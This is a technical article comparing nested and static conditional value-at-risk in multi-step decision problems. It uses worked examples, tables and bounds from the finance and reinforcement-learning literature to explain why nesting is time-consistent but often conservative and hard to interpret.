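# Nested conditional value-at-risk: why it is conservative and hard to interpret

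## Conditional value-at-risk over one step and over many

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α measures the risk of an uncertain cost as the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases. At α = 0.05, for example, it is the average over the worst 5% of cases. A smaller α is more cautious. Many authors use the confidence level 1 − α instead, so their 99% is α = 0.01. The measure comes from finance and insurance, where it is also called average value-at-risk, tail value-at-risk, conditional tail expectation and expected shortfall. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning (the training of agents by trial and error) have since adopted it for systems that must avoid rare disasters as well as do well on average.

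When costs arrive over a sequence of decisions, CVaR can be applied once or at every step. Static CVaR applies it once, to the total cost of the whole run. Nested CVaR, also called iterated or dynamic CVaR, works backwards from the end and applies it at each step to the current cost plus the risk value of the next step. Nesting keeps later decisions consistent with the original plan. However, it has a reputation for being too cautious and producing a value that is hard to interpret, and Rigter (2022) lists both as drawbacks in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*.

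### A single step

The definition starts from a simpler quantity, value-at-risk (VaR). For a random cost X, VaR at level α is the smallest threshold that the cost stays within with probability at least 1 − α:

VaR_α(X) = min { x : P(X ≤ x) ≥ 1 − α }

VaR does not depend on the size of the costs beyond the threshold. A firm with a 1% chance of losing a thousand and a firm with a 1% chance of losing a billion can have the same VaR at α = 0.05. CVaR takes these costs into account by averaging over them. When X has a continuous distribution, CVaR is the expected cost given that the cost is at or above VaR.

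Discrete outcomes need more care, because the worst fraction α may end partway through an outcome. Take a machine that costs nothing on 80% of days, 20 on 15% of days and 100 on the remaining 5%, and let α = 0.1. The worst tenth of days includes all the days that cost 100, which fill half of it. Days that cost 20 fill the other half, and only a third of those days fit. So

CVaR_0.1(X) = (0.05 × 100 + 0.05 × 20) / 0.1 = 60

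while VaR is 20. In general, writing v for VaR and p(x) for the probability of cost x,

CVaR_α(X) = { sum of p(x)·x over all x > v, plus (α − P(X > v))·v } / α

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) worked out this treatment in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* and describe it as splitting an atom of probability. Without the split, averaging only over costs strictly above VaR would give 100 for the machine, and averaging over all costs at or above VaR would give 40. CVaR is a coherent risk measure, but neither of these averages is coherent in general.

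A rule that turns a random cost into a number is a coherent risk measure if it meets four requirements. A cost that is never higher than another must not count as riskier (monotonicity). Adding a fixed amount to the cost must add the same amount to the risk (translation invariance), and multiplying the cost by a positive factor must multiply the risk by the same factor (positive homogeneity). The risk of a weighted average of two costs must be no higher than the same weighted average of their risks (convexity). VaR is not coherent because it can violate convexity, which formalizes the idea that diversification does not hurt.

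Under the discrete formula, if the single worst outcome has probability α or more, it fills the whole tail and CVaR equals the maximum cost. Rockafellar and Uryasev remark that this can easily happen in scenario trees, which show the possible developments at each step as branches with probabilities, because the first stage may have only a few branches. This will matter a good deal when CVaR is applied one step at a time.

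CVaR also has a second definition, as the solution of a small minimisation problem:

CVaR_α(X) = min over z of { z + E(max(X − z, 0)) / α }

Here E is the expectation, and z can be read as a reserve set aside to cover the cost. The formula adds to this reserve a penalty of 1/α times the expected amount by which the cost exceeds it, then minimises the total over z. For the machine, a reserve of 0 gives 80, a reserve of 100 gives 100, and a reserve of 20 gives 20 + 0.05 × 80 / 0.1 = 60, which is the minimum. The best reserve is VaR, so a single calculation gives both VaR and CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev first proved the formula for continuous losses in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999) and extended it to any distribution in a 2002 paper. The formula is useful in practice because one can minimise over z and the decision at the same time, often by linear programming, without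 first locating the tail.

### Many steps

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Following a policy for T steps produces costs C₁, C₂, …, C_T, and their sum varies from run to run.

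Static CVaR treats that sum as one random cost and ignores the order in which its parts arrived:

static CVaR = CVaR_α(C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T)

For nested CVaR the calculation begins at the end, with a risk value of zero after the last step, and moves backwards. If Vₜ(s) is the risk value of being in state s at step t, then

Vₜ(s) = c(s, π(s)) + CVaR_α( Vₜ₊₁(s′) )

where s′ is the random next state. The nested CVaR of the policy is V₁ at the starting state. To find the best policy, one replaces π(s) at each state by whichever action makes the right-hand side smallest. Over three steps the recursion unrolls to

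nested CVaR = C₁ + CVaR_α( C₂ + CVaR_α( C₃ ) )

with each CVaR computed from the state reached by then. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, point out what enters each of these CVaRs: a single number for each possible next state, its risk value, and not the full distribution of costs that might follow from it.

A two-step chain with no choices illustrates the difference. It is adapted from an example by Rigter that has different final costs but gives the same two risk values. At each step, transition A or transition B occurs, each with probability 0.5. The only cost comes at the end and is 4 after two A's, 2 after one of each, and 0 after two B's. The four possible runs are equally likely and cost 4, 2, 2 and 0.

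At α = 0.5, the worst half of the runs consists of the one that costs 4 and one of the two that cost 2, so static CVaR is 3. (A cost of 2 has probability one half, and only half of that probability belongs to the tail, as with the machine.) The calculation of nested CVaR starts with the second step. After an A, the final cost will be 4 or 2, and the worst half is 4. After a B, it will be 2 or 0, and the worst half is 2. At the start, then, the next state has a risk value of 4 or 2 with equal probability, and the worst half is again 4. So nested CVaR is 4, which is the highest cost the chain can produce and occurs in only a quarter of runs.

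The two approaches agree at the extremes of α and can differ only in between. At α = 1 the worst fraction includes every outcome, so CVaR is the plain expectation. An expectation of expectations is still the expectation, so both approaches give 2 for this chain. As α approaches 0, both become the worst case, since the maximum over one step of the maximum over the next is the overall maximum. Static CVaR in this chain reaches 4 once α falls to 0.25.

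### Why anyone nests

An agent that plans by minimising static CVaR may not want to carry out its own plan, even though static CVaR seems the obvious objective for avoiding runs with a very high total cost. Gagne and Dayan show this with a two-stage choice, which they state in rewards. The version below uses costs instead, with 2 added throughout so that no cost is negative. This raises every risk value by 2 and changes no ranking.

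At the start, going left costs 6 for certain. Going right costs nothing with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 it leads to a second stage. There the agent can either play safe, which costs 2 for certain, or gamble, which costs 1 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1.

Let α = 0.1 and compare the plans from the start. Going left is clearly bad. If the agent goes right, the worst tenth of runs are exactly those that reach the second stage. These runs cost 2 if the agent plays safe there, and an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 if it gambles. So the plan with the lower static CVaR is to go right and gamble if the second stage is reached.

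If it does come up, the agent evaluates its options again, still at α = 0.1. In the worst tenth of what can now happen, the gamble has a cost of 4, against 2 for playing safe, so the agent abandons the plan. It has learned nothing new about the gamble, but it now draws the worst tenth from a different set of cases. At the start, the whole second stage was the worst tenth, so only the average cost within that stage counted. Once the agent reaches the second stage, it counts only the worst tenth of that tenth.

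One remedy is a precommitted policy. The agent uses static CVaR to pick a plan at the start and follows it even where a fresh evaluation would reject it. Gagne and Dayan show that this amounts to adjusting α along the way. Here α rises from 0.1 at the start to 1 at the second stage, where the agent acts as if indifferent to risk.

Nested CVaR removes the reversal in a different way. The recursion evaluates the second stage first, at α = 0.1, which gives a risk value of 2 for playing safe and 4 for gambling. At the start, going right leads to a risk value of 0 with probability 0.9 and to the second stage's risk value with probability 0.1. That second outcome makes up exactly the worst tenth, so the plan with the gamble scores 4 and the plan with the safe option scores 2, the same ranking as at the second stage.

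| Evaluation at α = 0.1 | Go right, then play safe | Go right, then gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR, from the start | 2 | 1.3 |
| CVaR on reaching the second stage | 2 | 4 |
| Nested CVaR, from the start | 2 | 4 |

Time consistency requires that a plan at least as risky as another in every state tomorrow also be at least as risky today. Static CVaR violates this rule in the example. If the second stage is reached, the gamble is riskier than the safe option, and if it is not reached, the two plans cost the same. Yet the plan with the gamble has the lower risk value at the start.

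Cheridito and Kupper (2010), in *Composition of Time-Consistent Dynamic Monetary Risk Measures in Discrete Time*, show that every time-consistent risk measure in their class, which requires monotonicity and translation invariance, is a composition of one-step measures. If a plan has risk value v in tomorrow's state, then tomorrow it is exactly as risky as a certain cost of v. Because this holds in every state, time consistency requires today's evaluation to give the plan the same value as the random amount v, and evaluating v is a one-step problem. Using CVaR at each step while keeping time consistency therefore requires nesting it. Cheridito and Kupper include the nested measure among their examples, as dynamic average value-at-risk, and allow α to vary with time and past events.

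Even in this small problem, consistency leads the agent that follows nested CVaR to accept a static CVaR of 2 instead of 1.3 and an expected cost of 0.2 instead of 0.13. The precommitted policy achieves the lower figures, but only if something binds the agent to a gamble that it would reject if it applied its own criterion at that point. Whether this reversal is a defect in static CVaR or just the natural result of asking a different question at a later time is debatable. Either way, an agent that replans as it goes will not follow the plan for which the initial risk value was computed.

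Nesting also has a computational advantage. Under nested CVaR the best action depends only on the current state and step, so ordinary dynamic programming can find the best policy by solving the last step, then the one before it, and so on. Under static CVaR the best action can also depend on the costs already incurred, because they affect whether the run will end up in the tail. The lecture notes *DP for dynamic risk measures* (2026) give the usual fix, which is to include the accumulated cost in the state. This allows dynamic programming to work again but enlarges the state space.

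The iterated measure comes from actuarial science. In *The Iterated Cte*, Hardy and Wirch (2004) built a dynamic risk measure by iterating the conditional tail expectation (CTE), the actuaries' name for CVaR, backwards in time. They proved that the measure is coherent, and that it is consistent and relevant as Riedel (2003) defined those terms in *Dynamic coherent risk measures*. Consistency means that risk judgements do not contradict each other over time, and relevance means that any loss that is still possible carries positive risk.

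Their application was an insurance contract linked to the stock market, with guarantees at death and at maturity. Hardy described a version of it in the workshop report by Delbaen, Eisele and Hipp (2008), *Mini-Workshop*. The policyholder invests a single premium in a fund for ten years and receives the fund's balance at death or maturity, but never less than the premium. The insurer does not hedge, and covers the guarantee by holding capital in bonds. Hardy's recursion sets the risk value at each date equal to the CTE of the risk value at the next date, discounted for interest. The user chooses the interval between dates. With yearly intervals, calculating the capital for a new ten-year contract takes ten tail averages, each computed on the results of the one before.

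## How pessimism builds up from step to step

Each of the ten tail averages in Hardy's contract adds a risk margin to figures that already include the margins from all later years. This build-up is easiest to follow when the steps are independent.

Suppose that a run produces random costs C₁, …, C_T, that each cost becomes known at the end of its step, and that the costs are independent, so the earlier ones carry no information about the later ones. When the cost of a step is itself random, it belongs inside that step's CVaR. Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, write the recursion this way for an agent that hedges a one-year option by trading every day:

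Vₜ = CVaR_α( Cₜ + Vₜ₊₁ )

At the last step this gives CVaR_α(C_T), which is a fixed number, because nothing that happened earlier changes the distribution of C_T. One step earlier, the agent needs the CVaR of C_{T−1} plus that fixed number. By translation invariance the fixed number comes straight out, and what remains is CVaR_α(C_{T−1}) + CVaR_α(C_T). Repeating the move back to the start gives

nested CVaR = CVaR_α(C₁) + CVaR_α(C₂) + … + CVaR_α(C_T)

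The static CVaR of the same run cannot exceed this sum. CVaR_α(X + Y) is twice the CVaR of the average of X and Y, by positive homogeneity, and convexity keeps the CVaR of that average at or below the average of the two CVaRs. Hence CVaR_α(X + Y) ≤ CVaR_α(X) + CVaR_α(Y), a property called subadditivity, and the same holds for any number of costs. So with independent costs nested CVaR is at least as high as static CVaR at the same α. (With dependent costs the order can reverse.)

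When the steps are independent, the gap between nested and static CVaR is the benefit of diversification over time. A very high cost at one step usually comes with ordinary costs at the others, and static CVaR reflects this because it depends only on the total cost. Nested CVaR is instead the sum of the one-step CVaRs. Static CVaR would equal that sum if all the steps went badly in the same runs, since subadditivity becomes an equality for costs that rise and fall together.

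### Ten normal steps

For a normally distributed cost with mean μ and standard deviation σ, CVaR is μ + kσ, where k is the standard normal density at its upper α point, divided by α. At α = 5%, that point is 1.645 and k is 2.063.

Over T independent steps of this kind, nesting adds a margin of kσ at each step, so the nested CVaR is Tkσ above the expected total. The static CVaR is only √T·kσ above it, because the variances of independent steps add, making the total normal with standard deviation √T·σ. For ten steps, the nested margin is 20.6σ and the static margin is 6.5σ.

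For static CVaR to match the nested margin over two steps, α would have to be about 1 in 217 instead of the nominal 1 in 20. With four steps, it would have to be about 1 in 20,000, and with ten, about 1 in 11 billion. An agent that applies a 5% criterion at each of ten steps therefore sets aside as much as one that plans for the worst eleven-billionth of whole runs.

The nested figure is also the expected total when each of the ten costs falls in its own worst 5%. That event is even rarer, with a probability of 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The two probabilities differ because a run can reach the same total in other ways, such as through a few extreme costs and several moderately bad ones.

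The margin affects decisions because it differs between plans, and a plan with a guaranteed cost has none. The agent would accept a guaranteed cost 20σ above the expected total of the ten steps rather than take the steps, even though their total would exceed that amount only about once in eight billion runs.

### Shorter steps, larger margins

So far the problem has fixed the number of steps. Often the modeler chooses it, as in Hardy's recursion, and under nested CVaR that choice changes the result.

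Suppose the total cost over a year is normal with standard deviation S, and the year is divided into n independent steps of equal length. Each step has variance S²/n and standard deviation S/√n, so the nested margin is n times k times S/√n, which equals √n·kS. The static margin is kS for any n.

| Steps in the year | Nested margin at α = 5% | α that would keep the margin at 2.06S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.06S | 5% |
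| 12 (monthly) | 7.15S | 63% |
| 52 (weekly) | 14.9S | 84% |
| 365 (daily) | 39.4S | 95% |

Every row describes the same uncertain year, and the last column shows how far α has to move to undo the effect. With daily steps, a planner who wants the yearly margin of a single 5% CVaR must set α at about 95%, which means averaging over all but the best 5% of each day's outcomes. That level sounds nearly indifferent to risk, but applying the prudent-sounding 5% each day yields a margin of 39 standard deviations. Roorda and Schumacher (2012), in *Membership Conditions for Consistent Families of Risk Measures*, trace the difficulty to recursion, which makes it hard to keep comparable standards of prudence over different horizons. They expect even a "VaR of VaR's" to be very conservative.

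A risk measure can add up risks over independent steps without becoming more pessimistic as the number of steps grows. *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* (Kupper and Schachermayer, 2009) shows that any time-consistent risk measure that depends only on the distribution of the total cost must be additive over independent costs. One such measure is the entropic risk measure, (1/γ)·ln E(exp(γX)), where X is the cost and a larger γ is more cautious. For a normal cost with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ + γσ²/2. The margin above the mean is proportional to the variance, and the variances of independent costs add, so one yearly step and 365 daily steps give the same result.

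CVaR cannot behave like this because it is positively homogeneous, which means that doubling every cost doubles the margin. For normal costs, the margin must therefore be proportional to the standard deviation. The standard deviations of n short steps add up to √n times the standard deviation of the whole. The same argument applies to any coherent one-step measure that depends only on the distribution of the cost and puts a positive margin on normal costs. The entropic measure avoids this problem because it is not positively homogeneous, and doubling every cost quadruples its margin.

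A continuous-time version of nested CVaR therefore requires a one-step measure that becomes milder as the steps shrink. Madan, Pistorius and Stadje (2013), in *On dynamic spectral risk measures, a limit theorem and optimal portfolio allocation*, obtain such limits for a class of measures that includes CVaR, but only under what they call a non-standard scaling of the parameters. Pichler and Schlotter (2020), in *Quantification of Risk in Classical Models of Finance*, build the requirement into their definition of a usable, or "divisible", family of one-step measures. Their main condition is that the risk of a normal shock with variance Δt, divided by Δt, approaches a finite number s as Δt goes to zero. CVaR at a fixed α fails this condition because the shock has risk k√Δt, so the ratio is k/√Δt, which grows without limit.

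Pichler and Schlotter apply a different coherent measure, the mean semi-deviation, to a stock-price example. The measure is the expected cost plus β times the average amount by which the cost exceeds its mean. In their model the price moves up or down by a fixed percentage at each step, with probabilities close to one half. For a holder of the stock, applying the measure is equivalent to taking an ordinary expectation with a lower probability of an up-move. At β = 0.5 that probability falls from about 0.5 to about 0.375, however short the step.

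Repeating so large a shift hundreds of times makes the valuation extremely pessimistic. For a stock with 20% yearly volatility and an interest rate of zero, their formula gives the most a cautious buyer would pay today to receive the stock's price in a year. This is 95% of today's price with one yearly step, 84% with monthly steps and 38% with daily steps, and it approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

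If β instead shrinks in proportion to √Δt, the margin of each step becomes proportional to its length, and the total risk grows linearly with time. In the limit, risk aversion becomes an extra drift in the unfavorable direction, equal to s times the volatility times the slope of the value function. The one-step measure affects this limit only through the number s. *Expectiles In Risk Averse Stochastic Programming and Dynamic Optimization* (2023) describes the same one-directional drift for nested expectiles, another family of coherent measures. Rescaling removes the dependence on step length, but the designer then has to choose s directly, as a penalty for risk per unit of time, and the familiar 5% or 1% levels offer little guidance.

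### A sure loss of 4

The problem arises with margins above the mean and also with rare disasters several steps away, where it can change behaviour drastically. Gagne and Dayan illustrate this second case with a small tree.

This example extends the two-stage choice from the previous section but uses the original figures, in which every cost is 2 lower and some costs become gains. Going left now costs 4, and going right gains 2 unless it leads to the second stage, state B, where playing safe used to cost nothing.

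Gagne and Dayan now add a remote danger. Either action at B leads to a state D with probability 0.1. From D, the agent escapes at no cost with probability 0.9 and moves to a state E with probability 0.1. At E, the cost is 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise.

The probability of the loss of 5 is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 from B, but only 0.0001 from the start, because the agent has a 10% chance of reaching B. If the agent goes right and plays safe at B, the worst tenth of runs are those that reach B, and their average cost is 5 × 0.001 = 0.005. Static CVaR at α = 0.1 is therefore 0.005 for going right and 4 for going left, so going right is clearly better by this measure.

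The nested calculation starts from the far end:

- At E, the loss of 5 has probability 0.1 and fills the worst tenth exactly. The risk value of E is 5.
- At D, the worst tenth consists of the move to E, so D also has a risk value of 5.
- At B, both actions lead to D with probability 0.1, and B has a risk value of 5 whichever one the agent takes.
- At the start, going right leads to B with probability 0.1, so going right has a risk value of 5.

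Going left has a risk value of 4, and the agent goes left. It accepts a guaranteed loss of 4 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 5, and it gives up a 9-in-10 chance of gaining 2.

Each step of this calculation looks reasonable on its own, because at each node the agent considers the worst tenth of what can happen next, as it would in a one-step problem. But the calculation at B represents D only by the number 5, which doesn't show that the agent has a 99% chance of leaving D unharmed.

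### Saturation at the worst case

The arithmetic becomes clearer in a stripped-down version. Suppose that a loss L occurs only if the bad branch comes up at each of T steps in a row, each time with probability p, and that every other path costs nothing. A one-step CVaR can count an outcome at up to 1/α times its probability, but never at more than certainty. Static CVaR applies this multiplier once, to the whole path, while nested CVaR applies it at every step:

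static CVaR = L × min(1, pᵀ/α)

nested CVaR = L × (min(1, p/α))ᵀ

With α = 0.1, nesting can multiply the weight of the loss by up to 10 at each step, or 10,000 over four steps. In Gagne and Dayan's tree, the loss has a probability of 0.0001, so nesting raises its weight to 1, as if the loss were certain. The table keeps their loss of 5 and varies p.

| Chance of the bad branch at each step | Chance of the loss | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
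|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00000625 | 0.0003 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 3.125 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.6561 | 5 | 5 |

The loss goes from a remote possibility in the second row to the most likely result in the last, but the nested value stays the same because it equals the worst case once p reaches α. When p is below α, the nested value does respond to probability, but in the first row it is still a thousand times the static value.

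In any tree, if every branch on the path to the highest possible total cost has probability at least α, nested CVaR equals that cost, no matter how unlikely the path is as a whole. The two-step chain in the previous section is an example.

Users of scenario trees can easily meet the condition by accident. A tree with ten equally likely branches at each step saturates at every α up to 10%, so a nested CVaR at 5% is a worst-case analysis. Over ten steps, such a tree has ten billion paths. The static 5% tail contains 500 million of them, while the nested value depends only on the worst one. Avoiding saturation at 5% requires more than 20 equally likely branches per step, which makes the tree grow faster.

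Shrinking the steps and rescaling the measure does not necessarily help. *Extending Time-consistent Convex Risk Measures from Discrete to Continuous Time* (Stadje, 2010) approximates continuous time by d random walks, each moving up or down with equal probability, so every step has 2ᵈ equally likely branches. The one-step CVaR is rescaled so that a limit exists, but the limit no longer depends on α once α is below 1/2ᵈ. With a single random walk, every level under 50% gives the same continuous-time risk measure. This happens because each walk can move in only two ways. With normal steps, k would rise from 2.06 at α = 5% to 3.37 at α = 0.1%.

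Without rescaling, saturation and short steps make each other worse. In the stock model above, the chance of a down-move is slightly over one half, so at any α up to 50% nested CVaR values the stock as if it fell at every step. To receive next year's price, a buyer using nested CVaR would pay at most 82% of today's price with one yearly step, 50% with monthly steps and 2% with daily steps. These limits are the same at α = 50% as at α = 0.1%.

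## When nested CVaR exceeds static CVaR, and when it does not

At the same α, nested CVaR is higher than static CVaR for some costs and lower for others, as Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2012) show by example in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*. In every comparison so far, nested CVaR has been at least as high, and for independent costs it always is. People may expect this to hold in general because a tail average of tail averages sounds more extreme than a single tail average. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian report that practitioners often hold this view, and that managers they spoke to feared "overly conservative" assessments. They find the same argument, made informally, in earlier papers by Roorda and Schumacher.

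### One tree, two costs

The example uses a two-step tree with four equally likely branches at each step, so there are 16 equally likely outcomes. The level is α = 3/4. The table shows the simplest version, in which the two costs, X and Y, are each either 0 or 1 in every outcome.

| Cost | First branch | Second branch | Third branch | Fourth branch | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
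| X | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Y | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

Under X, twelve of the 16 outcomes cost 1. These are exactly the worst three quarters, so static CVaR is 1. The nested calculation first finds the risk value of each branch. This is 1 for the first two branches. In each of the other two, the worst three of the four outcomes cost 1, 1 and 0, so the risk value is 2/3. The calculation then averages the risk values of the worst three branches, which are 1, 1 and 2/3, so nested CVaR is 8/9.

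For Y the order is reversed, and nested CVaR exceeds static CVaR. Only nine outcomes cost 1, so the worst twelve include three that cost nothing, and static CVaR is 9/12. But in each of the first three branches, the worst three outcomes all cost 1. Each of these branches therefore has a risk value of 1, and together they make up the worst three quarters at the first step, so nested CVaR is also 1.

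In the original example, the low outcome is −M, where M can be any number above −1. The nested value of X is then (8 − M)/9 and the static value of Y is (3 − M)/4, while the static value of X and the nested value of Y stay at 1. As M increases, the gap between the nested and static values grows without limit for both X and Y.

A level of 3/4 is much milder than the levels people use in practice, but the reversal does not depend on it. Here is an illustration at α = 0.1. With probability 0.05, the first step reveals a fault that is certain to cost 1. With probability 0.95 it reveals no fault, but a cost of 1 still follows with probability 1/19. The overall probability of the cost is 0.05 + 0.95/19 = 0.1, so static CVaR is 1. For nested CVaR, the fault branch has a risk value of 1 and the other branch has (1/19)/0.1 = 0.53. The worst tenth at the first step consists of the whole fault branch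 and an equal amount of probability from the other:

nested CVaR = (0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.53) / 0.1 = 0.76

### Why the order can reverse

Static CVaR ranks the runs from all branches together, so its tail can include a much larger share of one branch than of another. In the fault example, it includes every run from the fault branch and only one in 19 of the others. Nested CVaR applies the same 10% inside each branch. In the branch without a fault, 10% is nearly twice the share of costly runs, so harmless runs lower the average. In the fault branch, nested CVaR averages only the worst 10% of runs, while static CVaR includes them all, but this doesn't raise the average because every run there costs the same.

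The shares of the branches that static CVaR includes in its tail average α when weighted by probability, so if it includes more than α of one branch, it must include less than α of another. Nesting at the same α is therefore stricter than static CVaR in some branches and milder in others, and the result depends on which effect is larger. Nested CVaR is usually higher when outcomes still vary a great deal within the bad branches. It can be lower when early news settles the outcome in the bad branches while a danger of similar size remains in the good ones. An ordinary system fits this second pattern if half of its failures give a warning at the first step and the other half give none.

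In a second example, with α = 0.1, nested CVaR falls much further below static CVaR. With probability 0.1, the first step leads to a certain cost of 1. Otherwise, the cost is 100 with probability 0.001 and 0 the rest of the time. The CVaR of this second branch is 0.001 × 100 / 0.1 = 1, the same as that of the first, so nested CVaR is 1. The worst tenth of whole runs consists of all the runs that cost 100, which have a total probability of 0.0009, and enough runs that cost 1 to make up the remaining 0.0991. Static CVaR is therefore (0.09 + 0.0991)/0.1 ≈ 1.89. It is higher because the worst tenth includes the costly runs from both branches, while nested CVaR averages branch values that are both 1.

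The shortfall cannot get much worse than this. If no outcome has a negative cost, static CVaR is at most 2 − α times nested CVaR at the same level. For two steps the argument is short:

- Let branch i have probability pᵢ and CVaR rᵢ, and let qᵢ be its share of the static tail, which is at most pᵢ/α.
- The branch contributes at most rᵢ times the larger of pᵢ and qᵢ to static CVaR. If qᵢ is the smaller, one could raise the branch's total weight to pᵢ without counting any outcome at more than 1/α times its probability, and that would give at most pᵢrᵢ. If qᵢ is the larger, the average cost of the tail runs within the branch is at most rᵢ.
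- Since qᵢ exceeds pᵢ by at most (1 − α)qᵢ, static CVaR is at most the sum of pᵢrᵢ plus (1 − α) times the sum of qᵢrᵢ.
- Both sums are weighted averages of the branch CVaRs in which no branch counts at more than 1/α times its probability. Nested CVaR is the highest average of this kind, so neither sum exceeds it.

The same factor holds for longer trees by induction over the steps. So for non-negative costs, nested CVaR is more than half of static CVaR for any number of steps.

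### The product of the levels

In the other direction the gap can be far larger. Suppose that the level at step t is αₜ, which may differ from step to step. The multipliers of the separate steps compound, so over the whole run the recursion can count an outcome at up to 1/(α₁α₂…α_T) times its probability. Static CVaR at level α₁α₂…α_T has the same limit for the whole run and no separate limits for the steps. Every reweighting open to the nested measure is also open to this static one, so

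nested CVaR at levels α₁, …, α_T ≤ static CVaR at level α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T

*Stochastic Programming of Time-Consistent Extensions of AVaR* (Densing, 2014) proves that when every stage uses the same level α, nested CVaR never exceeds static CVaR at level αᵀ. This upper bound depends only on the distribution of the total cost, so it holds however the same outcomes are arranged on a tree.

At α = 5%, the upper bound on nested CVaR is static CVaR at a level of 1 in 400 for two steps, 1 in 160,000 for four and about 1 in 10 trillion for ten. Nested CVaR for the independent normal steps in the previous section is below this bound.

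The ceiling implies that nested CVaR never exceeds static CVaR at level α if the product of the step levels is at least α, because static CVaR rises as its level falls. For example, the product is exactly α when one step uses CVaR at level α and all the others use the expectation. Iancu and colleagues show that if the product is below α, some cost has a higher nested CVaR than static CVaR. Their result holds on a tree with equally likely branches, provided that no level is so low that its CVaR is already the worst case. Using the same α at every step gives a product of αᵀ, which is below α unless α = 1, so nested CVaR can exceed static CVaR on any sufficiently fine tree.

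Iancu and colleagues also measure how much higher. For non-negative costs, the nested value is at most α/(α₁α₂…α_T) times the static value, or equal to it if this ratio is below 1. With the same level at every step the factor becomes

1/αᵀ⁻¹

This is because the worst fraction αᵀ of runs lies inside the worst fraction α. When costs cannot be negative, the total cost in the smaller tail cannot exceed the total in the larger one. Dividing these totals by αᵀ and α, respectively, gives the average costs, so the average in the smaller tail is at most α/αᵀ times the average in the larger one.

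Gagne and Dayan's remote loss of 5 reaches this limit. Over four steps at α = 0.1, its nested CVaR is 1/0.1³ = 1,000 times its static CVaR. Any loss confined to a single path also reaches the limit if each branch on that path has a probability of α or less.

The condition on negative costs is essential because, with costs of both signs, static CVaR can be zero or negative while nested CVaR is positive, and then no factor relates the two. If the lowest possible cost is known, one can subtract it first and apply the factor to the remainder. In the example with X and Y, the gap for X grows without limit as M rises when costs are measured from 0, but the static value is always 9/8 of the nested value when both are measured from the lowest cost, −M.

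Iancu and colleagues suggest that a firm could multiply a static risk value by such a factor to get a safe estimate of the time-consistent value. They compare this with the Basel banking rules, under which banks multiplied a ten-day VaR at the 1% level by 3 to set minimum capital. For nested CVaR at α = 1%, however, the factor that covers every non-negative cost is 100 over two steps and 10¹⁸ over ten. Without further assumptions about the cost, these factors are too large to use for setting capital.

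### What a guaranteed upper bound requires

Some users want a time-consistent measure that cannot fall below static CVaR, so that planning step by step never understates the risk of the whole run. Using the same α at every step does not guarantee this, as X shows. The levels that do guarantee it follow from the same mismatch of shares.

Consider a node that the process reaches with probability P. Static CVaR at level α leaves out a fraction 1 − α of all runs. If P is at most 1 − α, the runs it leaves out could include nearly everything that passes through the node, so that only the very worst outcome there counts. To be safe for every possible cost, the nested measure must then use the worst case at that node. If P is greater than 1 − α, static CVaR must include at least a fraction

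(P − (1 − α)) / P

of the runs through the node, and CVaR at this level is strict enough.

In the fault example, the branch without a fault has probability 0.95 and α is 0.1, so the required level is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, instead of 0.1. At that level the branch's risk value is 1, and the nested value rises from 0.76 to 1, which equals the static CVaR.

On a tree with N equally likely branches at every node, each node after the first step has P = 1/N, so the required level becomes 1 − N(1 − α). The two-step condition of Iancu and colleagues is therefore that the first level be at most α and the second at most 1 − N(1 − α). A level of 1/N or less is always strict enough at either step, because it selects only the worst branch. With N = 4, the second step must use the worst case unless α is above 0.8125. In the example with X and Y, α is 0.75, so only the worst case would have been safe at the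 second step.

If both steps use the same α, the condition holds only when α is at most 1/N or α = 1. When α is at most 1/N, nested CVaR equals the highest possible cost, and when α = 1, both measures equal the expected cost. For any α in between, some cost on the tree has a nested CVaR below its static CVaR.

It also matters which step uses the worst case. CVaR at the first step followed by the worst case at the second is always an upper bound for static CVaR, but the worst case followed by CVaR is not. Iancu and colleagues give a counterexample at α = 1/2. (Their printed probabilities add up to 1.1, and lowering one of them from 0.5 to 0.4 fixes this without changing the result.) One branch has losses of 1 and 0 with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4. The other has losses of 0 and 0.4 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3. Each branch has a CVaR of 0.4, so taking the worse branch also gives 0.4, whereas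 static CVaR is (0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4)/0.5 = 0.44. Taking the worst case at the first step cannot undo the averaging at the second, which has already reduced the first branch to 0.4 despite its possible loss of 1.

Iancu and colleagues prove that, for every cost, the node-by-node levels above give the lowest coherent, time-consistent upper bound on static CVaR. For each node, they collect all the conditional probabilities that static CVaR's reweightings can produce there, and then allow every combination of them across nodes. Any coherent, time-consistent upper bound must allow the same combinations, so none can be lower.

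At ordinary levels, this best bound mostly replaces CVaR with the worst case after the first step. With α = 5%, every node that the process reaches with probability 95% or less must use the worst case, and so must all its descendants. At most one node at each step can be an exception. Iancu and colleagues conclude that regulators who want a safe, time-consistent counterpart to static CVaR should use measures that become more conservative over time. This is mathematically correct, but at α = 5% it usually means ignoring all probabilities beyond the first step.

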